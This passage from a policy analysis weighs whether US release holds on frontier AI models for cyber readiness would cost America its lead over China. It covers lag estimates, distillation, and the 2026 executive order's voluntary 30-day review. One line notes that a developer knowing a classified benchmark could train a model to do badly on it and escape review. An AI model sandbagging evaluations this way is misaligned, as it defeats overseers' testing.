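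The US government has not always put the race first either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened chip export controls, letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. An administration willing to trade some of its advantage for chip sales could presumably trade some for security. Abiri cites testimony from 2023 in which Amodei warned that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries. In November 2026, Amodei delayed one of Anthropic's own models and asked for a law that would let the government call for pauses. He may have changed his mind, but a person can also fear losing a race and still think a particular delay is justified.

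Whether a delay is worth it depends partly on where the race ends. The space race would end when one country put people on the Moon. In the Action Plan, the prize is the largest AI ecosystem. A country has to keep that lead year after year, so a few weeks seldom decide the contest. A few weeks might be decisive if the race ends at superintelligence and the first country to reach it gains lasting control. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials who see the race this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. The plan does not mention superintelligence, and even in a race to build it, a release hold would not stop a company from using its finished model internally to build the next one.

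The US could also lose the race through a security breach. General release puts a model within reach of foreign intelligence services and criminals as well as American businesses. If hackers used Magpie to steal the weights of Corvid's next model, the US would lose the lead that the rushed release was meant to protect. In Paris, Vance promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", and holding back a model that is very good at hacking would be one way to keep that promise. This reasoning works only while rivals lack an equally good model, and only if officials think a serious attack is likely enough to justify the delay.

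Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged the United States to compete fiercely, argued that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it for safety work. He meant work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the same logic applies to patching. Thirty days of patching would use about a sixth of a six-month lead and all of a one-month lead. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed a government that would want to use its lead this way, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe. Their objection is strong for loss of control, the danger that worries them most, but weaker for cyberattacks, which the White House named as a danger in its own plan and had begun to act on by the summer of 2026.

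## Whether a hold would cost the United States its lead over China

The third premise is that a release hold would make the United States lose part of its lead over China. How much it would lose depends on how long the lead is, how much the wait slows the American company's next model, and whether Chinese developers can keep working at full speed without access to the held model.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

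On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Anyone could download it. The research institute Epoch AI notes that R1 came close to OpenAI's best models on some tests, although DeepSeek had trained it with a fraction of the computing power. American technology shares lost $1 trillion, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. A week after the release, Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries".

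Opponents of regulation in Washington took R1 as proof that the American lead was too small for the country to risk new rules, while Amodei argued that it made controls on chip exports more important. Both sides wanted to protect the lead, but only the argument about rules counts against a release hold.

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" policy, which is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to be used across more than 70 per cent of the economy and society by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", which includes working hard to catch up in chip production, and predicts that China will do best in applications.

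The Chinese models released in 2026 were harder for Washington to dismiss. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, all with open weights. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) says the Chinese advances left Washington needing to choose a direction for its AI policy.

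### How far behind the Chinese models are

A lag in months is how long ago the United States had a model of the same ability. This is hard to measure because companies release models in jumps. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI gives R1 about 139 points, which puts it between OpenAI's o1-mini (about 137, September 2024) and o1 (about 143, December 2024). R1 was therefore 130 days behind if measured from o1-mini and 34 days behind if measured from o1. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's models and measure the distance between the lines.

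CAISI also gives each model one overall score and fits trend lines to the scores. It calculates them with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

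CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. A 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only two months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, which leaves almost no room for a gap to show. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. The same problem affects the 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models that Caixin Global (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but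 it committed to its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its setup.

GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Its hacking ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got a similar result from its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

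For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes asked models to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running any code the model chose on the target, which the best American models achieved for 20 flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, although the network had no defenders.

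The joint assessment does not give Kimi K3's lag in months, and outside estimates vary widely. Chris McGuire, a former official interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, estimates a lag of about six months in hacking and puts China six to eight months behind overall. The newsletter Interconnects suggests three to five months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks. The low estimates rely on general tests, where Kimi K3 did much better than in hacking.

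In Epoch AI's longer, steadier record, Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and late May 2026.

By late November there were signs that the gap might widen. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months, but this is a warning, not a test result.

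| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | Kimi K3, one writer's judgement | 3 to 5 months |
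| Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026 | China as a whole, one expert's judgement | 6 to 8 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models, possible future lag | Up to 9 months |

### How much of the lead a hold would use

Let L be the lead and H the length of the hold, both in days, and let f be the fraction of the hold that becomes a delay in development. If f is 0, Corvid Labs works on the successor to Magpie as fast as it would without a hold. If f is 1, all work on the successor stops until the hold ends. The hold therefore delays development by fH days, which is fH/L of the lead.

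CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is the newest official measurement of overall ability. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 187 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, so 180 days is a reasonable round figure for L. The longest review under the June 2026 order is 30 days, and the abandoned May draft had a 90-day window.

| Length of hold | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 30 days | 0% | 8% | 17% |
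| 90 days | 0% | 25% | 50% |

At f = 1, a 90-day hold would use three quarters of a 120-day lead, which is in the middle of the Interconnects range, and a third of a nine-month lead. At the same f, an 18-day hold would more than use up a two-week lead. But a company can lose two weeks to a failed training run, so a lead that short would hardly be safe even without a hold.

The value of f matters more than the exact value of L. Corvid's engineers can still use Magpie internally during a hold, which keeps f low, and the chips that would have served Magpie's customers could even go to research. But senior staff may spend weeks dealing with officials, and Corvid loses income and what it would have learned from its users. For a short hold that doesn't restrict internal use, f is probably much closer to 0 than to 1. If the government also restricted internal use, f would rise sharply.

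Even at f = 0, the public gets Magpie late. Measurements such as CAISI's depend on release dates, so a 30-day hold on every American model would cut the measured lead from 180 days to 150, even though American research would be just as far ahead. This loss happens only once. Suppose Corvid would otherwise finish and release a model every 100 days, and each must wait 30 days.

| Model | Release day, no hold | Release day, 30-day holds, f = 0 | Release day, 30-day holds, f = 0.5 |
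|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Second | 200 | 230 | 245 |
| Third | 300 | 330 | 360 |
| Fourth | 400 | 430 | 475 |

At f = 0, every model is 30 days late, and the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. It grows only when development slows. At f = 0.5, each hold sets development back another 15 days, so 12 holds would use up a 180-day lead if nothing else changed. A standing mandatory hold is therefore riskier for the lead than a one-off hold of the same length, unless its designers keep f low.

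### What Chinese developers take from released models

Contrary to the third premise, some Chinese progress depends on American releases because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. McGuire describes companies querying an American model hundreds of thousands or millions of times, and notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales to China.

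A model that isn't on general release is much harder to distil. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the abilities that China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The essay *America First* also describes it as plausible that slowing American models would slow open models elsewhere.

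If a hold also slows Chinese development by a fraction g, the share of the lead it uses becomes (f − g)H/L. With a 90-day hold (H), a 180-day lead (L) and f = 0.5, the hold uses 25 per cent of the lead if g is 0 and 12.5 per cent if g is 0.25. If g were larger than f, the hold would lengthen the lead.

Nobody has measured g well, but it is probably above zero. The best evidence is a Business Times report in which a person familiar with the matter attributes part of GLM-5.5's delay to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. But g may be small. McGuire says distillation replaces only part of the training process, and Chinese developers could keep distilling older American models during a hold. American companies also have a commercial reason to emphasise the problem. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) reports that Anthropic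 blamed unauthorised distillation for its rivals' rapid progress while urging tighter export controls.

### Why a few weeks might matter anyway

Defenders of the premise can accept this arithmetic and still object to a hold, because they care about customers as well as research. The Action Plan defines victory as having the largest AI ecosystem, and a company earns its place in an ecosystem by selling products. While Magpie is held, Corvid earns nothing from it to spend on chips. A bank in Jakarta or a ministry in Nairobi that needs a model this month might choose Kimi K3 instead, build its systems around it and stay with it for years.

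The Chinese alternatives are good enough to make this a real risk. A government that downloads an open-weight model can adapt it and run it on its own machines, and no official in Washington can switch it off. Many of the models are cheap. UK AISI estimates that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gul points out that China has dozens of strong developers, so a customer who dislikes one has others to try. In July 2026, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned that premature restrictions on open-weight models would hand the field to China. The same worry applies to release holds, though the companies were not writing about them.

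However, a hold on Magpie leaves Corvid's previous model on sale, so the bank in Jakarta would compare Kimi K3 with that model, and most work doesn't require the newest version. Corvid loses only the extra income Magpie would have brought in, and some customers will buy Magpie a month later. Switching to Kimi K3 is also not easy. McGuire notes that it needs advanced chips, almost all of them American-made, and that Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), more than some versions of the leading American models cost.

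The commercial objection is much stronger against a hold that withdraws a model people already use. A bank that has built a service on Magpie and loses it overnight has to find a substitute immediately, and will remember that when it next chooses a supplier. The objection is also stronger against holds without a known end date, because customers can plan around a 30-day wait but not an indefinite one.

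The other main reply is that the United States has more computing power. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. At that rate, an American company that lost a month of development could make it up in a little over a month.

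Parrack, however, is defending "pacing", which means slowing research while companies continue to sell their models. A release hold stops the sale while research continues. His figures on research speed therefore help the case for a hold more than his point that the United States could put nine times as many AI systems to work, because the newest model would be unavailable for part of the time. The speed estimate is also hard to reconcile with the gap between the two countries, which narrowed on several measures in 2026 despite the American advantage in chips. Distillation may explain some of that narrowing. Parrack also considers whether China could pool its computing power while American companies could not, and whether export controls could fail.

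The size of the gap also limits how long a hold can be useful. UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download a similar model without working safeguards. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. UK AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match a jump that large, and Kimi K3 had not done so in July. Still, anyone planning a hold for cyber readiness should expect months, not years. A 30-day hold fits easily within that period, but a 90-day hold could take up most of it.

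### China's own checks before release

The Chinese government can also make developers wait to release their models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, kept security assessments and algorithm filings for any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services.

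A 2024 technical standard sets out what the assessment involves and lists 31 risks, from content that undermines socialist values to copyright infringement. A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those. The model must also refuse to answer at least 95 per cent of a sample from a separate list of questions it should not answer.

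The wait for official approval can last months. The search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. Until then, only invited users and business customers had access, much as with Project Glasswing. China therefore already has something close to a standing mandatory hold, and its developers reached their 2026 position under it.

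But an American hold for cyber readiness would have no Chinese equivalent, at least for now, because the Chinese system has little to do with hacking. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks and it refused none of them, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Z.ai and Moonshot still published both models for anyone to download. The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer awaiting registration can keep using its model internally and build the next one.

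China's leaders have said they take AI risks seriously. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for laws, risk warnings and emergency response systems. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments were both voicing concern. These statements make a future Chinese rule on dangerous models more likely, but they are not yet a reason for American officials to expect Beijing to match a hold.

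For now, American policy constrains Chinese developers more than Beijing's safety rules do. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts their access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, the Business Times reports. That would add at least six months, about twice the length of a 90-day hold on an American model.

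## The 2026 executive order and its voluntary 30-day review

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a review that any AI developer can decline. Senior officials had spent the previous two months worrying about one AI model and arguing over how much control to take over the next. The order is the best evidence for the fourth premise, because the officials behind it wanted to win the race and had a strong reason to make companies wait, but still left the decision to the companies.

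### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method in which the model received a program and its source code on an isolated machine, with a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where the program might fail and ran it to check. If it found something, it wrote a report with a working demonstration, and another copy of the model then judged whether the flaw was real and important.

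One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When another computer confirmed which data it had received, OpenBSD checked where the confirmed range ended but not where it began. If an attacker gave a starting point about two billion places from the real one, OpenBSD treated the same number as both too low and too high, and crashed. A thousand attempts to find flaws in OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

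The bigger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) mentions accusations that the company was overhyping the model. But *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also calls the model a step up from earlier ones, with significant gains in simulated multi-step attacks.

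The announcement alarmed the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. The problem soon extended beyond Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that by May OpenAI had a model, GPT-5.5, that was almost as capable as Anthropic's.

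### The dispute over who could use it

The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. The company had refused to give the military unconditional use of its software, so the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk and Trump had told agencies to stop using its products. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) describes how agencies began testing the company's Mythos Preview model despite that instruction.

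At the end of April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, on top of the roughly 50 organisations that already had it. According to The Star's summary, officials had security concerns and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the newcomers without hindering the government's own use. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that an official anonymously confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg. Anthropic told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about further partners.

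Kahn writes that the White House blocked the expansion, and calls the result "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model, but the reports describe opposition rather than a legal order. The episode therefore resembles a requested hold, though at an earlier stage, because Anthropic had already ruled out general release and the dispute was about partners. The hold lasted about five weeks. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number the White House had objected to. The company said it had worked closely with the government, among others, in the preceding weeks. In October it opened a larger programme to which any security team can apply.

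The White House had slowed the spread of an American model during a race it wanted to win, which counts against the fourth premise. But the episode is poor evidence that officials would impose a hold for cyber readiness. Many of the organisations that joined in June ran power, water or healthcare systems, and they could not use the model to find flaws in those systems while they waited. One of the two reported reasons concerned the government's share of computing power. The White House also did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, Kahn reports.

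### From drug-style approval to a 90-day draft

In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to the summary in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, went further on television on 6 May, saying companies should release future models that might create vulnerabilities only after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026)). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, so a similar system for AI would be a standing, mandatory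 hold on releases. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Departments also fought over who would do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading it through CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job too, according to a Washington Post story that Kahn cites. Meanwhile, Bessent's Treasury was leading much of the response to Mythos Preview.

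The draft that emerged was far milder than Hassett's idea. Its 90-day review was voluntary, and a clause disclaimed mandatory licensing. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the full text.

### Who stopped the signing

Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May alongside technology executives. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already on planes. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had spoken with David Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta since the previous evening. Musk denied stopping the order (The Standard's *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*). Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that the order's opponents found allies among the vice president's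 staff and at the National Economic Council, whose director had proposed drug-style approval for AI models two weeks earlier.

Most of what the public knows about Sacks's objections comes from Politico, which both Kahn and Gizmodo cite. He argued that companies were already cooperating, and that a federal review could slow them down and give China an edge. He also feared that the voluntary review would work like a licence in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. His objections surprised officials, because earlier that week he had reportedly said he would not oppose the plan.

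Other complaints were more practical. One industry source asked Axios why the Treasury would lead on software flaws, and whether a company could still share its model with allied governments' testers during the 90 days. Some explanations for the cancellation were less principled. Politico reported that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. Another Axios source attributed the cancellation to Trump's dislike of regulation and called the order "just something doomers wanted".

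Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the draft, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who run competing AI companies, opposed it or at least raised concerns. Because the industry was divided, Trump didn't have to choose between security officials and the whole industry, which helps explain how the order came back so quickly.

### What changed in twelve days

Wiles revived the order with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that their models would only become more powerful and that it couldn't delay an order forever. Aides worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough of the industry supported a 30-day window, and aides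 finished the wording the next morning.

The signed text is almost identical to the May draft. The White House cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30, named the Commerce Secretary where the draft had named only the head of NIST, and tidied some phrases.

Some accounts of the negotiations are hard to reconcile with the draft that Gizmodo printed. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the cancelled version as stricter. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter window, the voluntary status and a limit to advanced models, while others pushed for a mandatory review. Sacks and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, had also pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. But the printed draft was already voluntary, applied only to models above a threshold, and contained the clause word for word. Sacks may have won those points before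 21 May, or he may have spent the next twelve days defending them.

The shorter window did address a real problem, the number of models under review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified, about six would have been under review at any time with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window. The shorter window also lets defenders, such as the hospitals and banks that might become trusted partners, start looking for flaws sooner, because their turn comes after the government's.

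### How the signed order works

Executive Order 14409 is mandatory for government agencies and voluntary for AI developers. It set two deadlines, 30 and 60 days after signing.

| Deadline | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2026 | Defense Department and the committee that oversees national security systems | Give priority to defending military and other national security networks |
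| 2 July 2026 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issue binding directives to civilian agencies, expand AI defence tools, and help local authorities and critical infrastructure get them |
| 2 July 2026 | Treasury | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| 2 July 2026 | Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws |
| 1 August 2026 | Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
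| 1 August 2026 | Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Create the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework |

If fifty organisations use models like Mythos Preview to scan the same software, its maintainers may receive fifty reports of one flaw and miss a more serious one. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent this. It coordinates the scanning, checks that the flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the patches. Companies can choose whether to take part. CSIS criticises the decision to put the Treasury in charge, because much of the government's technical expertise is in departments that the Treasury only has to consult.

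Suppose Corvid Labs is close to finishing its model Magpie. Under the framework, it can ask the government whether Magpie is a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model whose hacking ability brings it within the review. Officials test Magpie on the classified benchmark. The director of the NSA, which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, Trump's science adviser, CISA and others. CSIS worries that Wiles's role in this process puts political judgement ahead of technical judgement. The order requires officials to consult her when they design the process, but it doesn't name her among those the NSA director consults.

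If Magpie qualifies, Corvid can give the government access on, say, 1 September. The 30 days end on 1 October, when Corvid plans to give the model to other trusted partners. Corvid and the government choose those partners together, perhaps including a hospital network and a few banks. Corvid then releases Magpie to the public on a later date of its choice. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, so the practical delay for the public can be longer, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. WIRED instead describes the window as 30 days before public release.

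### Why 30 days of access is not a hold

The review gives the government early access to a model, so the order does not make release depend on what testers find. If they discovered something alarming on the twelfth day, Corvid could still launch Magpie on the thirteenth. The words "up to 30 days" limit how long the government has the model early and do not restrict when the company may sell it. Crossing the threshold makes a model eligible for review but does not mean it is unfit for release.

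Section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, protects companies less than it seems to, because section 5 says the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. If an official pressured Corvid to delay, Corvid could cite section 3(c) but could not sue under it.

A developer may not lose any time, because the framework lets it approach the government while a model is still under development, and the 30 days can overlap with the company's own safety tests. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), suggests that developers consider allowing for the window when they plan a release. If officials asked for the full 30 days and Corvid moved its launch from September to October, that would be a short hold made at the government's request, which Corvid could have refused.

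Thirty days is also too short for cyber readiness. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that software makers had fully patched fewer than one per cent of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's rules allow up to 135 days between telling a maker about a flaw and publishing the details. By June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them. A month of government testing might get the most dangerous flaws fixed, but would leave most of that work unfinished. The order doesn't define when systems are ready. The July deadlines required agencies to prioritise their defences but not to finish them, and no developer would have had to delay a release even if every agency had missed those deadlines.

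### How strongly the order supports the fourth premise

Sacks and Trump cited the race with China in opposing even a voluntary review, and that argument would count more heavily against a compulsory hold. The officials who took the danger most seriously, including Bessent, got only voluntary access. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded from the cancelled draft that a voluntary review was the most this administration would accept, not a first step toward a stricter one. CSIS doubts that the order will change much in practice, because five leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI.

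However, according to WIRED, Trump decided to sign because enough companies supported 30 days. He did not first need to be convinced that a delay was harmless. This suggests that he was responding to the industry at least as much as to China, and the industry's position can change. The argument about racing China also proved flexible, since WIRED reports that once the order was in place, Bessent could begin exploring talks with China about a similar cross-border framework.

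The order also builds much of what a compulsory system would need. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order, although voluntary, creates "significant institutional architecture", and Skadden thinks it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Sacks had warned Trump of this. Once the NSA has a benchmark, a threshold and staff who know how to test models, a later president or Congress would mainly have to make testing mandatory. The order is good evidence that the White House did not want a standing mandatory hold in June 2026, but it may have made one easier to introduce later.

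The order is much weaker evidence about one-off holds. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise and probably overreach. Trump then signed the order, but agencies had until August to write the process. In the meantime, the administration forced two Anthropic models offline.

### The framework that the White House kept secret

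A few days before the deadline, outsiders still did not know how the review would work, which models it would cover or whether it would be truly voluntary (Hess 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On 3 August an official said the framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had met its deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also kept the testing metrics secret (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

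The framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This emerged after top technology companies met at the White House on 4 August. The exemption is odd for a review based on hacking ability, because a company can withdraw a closed model or improve its safeguards after release but can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. It makes more sense if the lower-cost open models are too far behind the frontier to reach the threshold.

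Critics soon demanded the framework's text. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September, amid allegations that the secrecy could hide corruption or manipulation of AI. The advocacy group Protect Democracy was among the framework's critics. A coalition from both left and right also wanted the White House to publish it, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Stan writes that the companies that have read the rules are big, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Knowing the rules lets a company plan its releases around them, which gives it an advantage over small competitors that haven't seen them. The reported exemption would weaken this complaint, since many open-source developers might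 not need a review, but they can't confirm that without seeing the text. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. The questions might also reveal unfixed flaws that the NSA knows about. The order calls for the benchmark to be classified, but it does not call for secrecy about the framework, which sets out how companies take part and could presumably be published without the test questions.

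The secrecy also makes it harder to tell early access from a requested hold. If an official asks Corvid for a second month with Magpie, Corvid's customers and competitors can't check whether the framework provides for the extra month or the official is adding a condition.

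## The models the government held back in June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed an order that left release dates to developers, his administration barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a new model to approved customers at the White House's request. These cases are the strongest evidence against the fourth premise, which is that officials who want to win the race will not impose a release hold. But the original argument is about holds for cyber readiness, and officials gave several different reasons for their actions in June.

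### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had much stronger ones and went on general sale. Fable 5's classifiers blocked answers to requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too, so that a user who got past them would usually reach harmless material rather than the model's dangerous abilities.

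A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), people close to the matter said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch.

Relations between the White House and Anthropic were already strained. Around the start of June, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that officials had learned that a foreign organisation had access to Mythos. The White House said the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said it was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing the threat.

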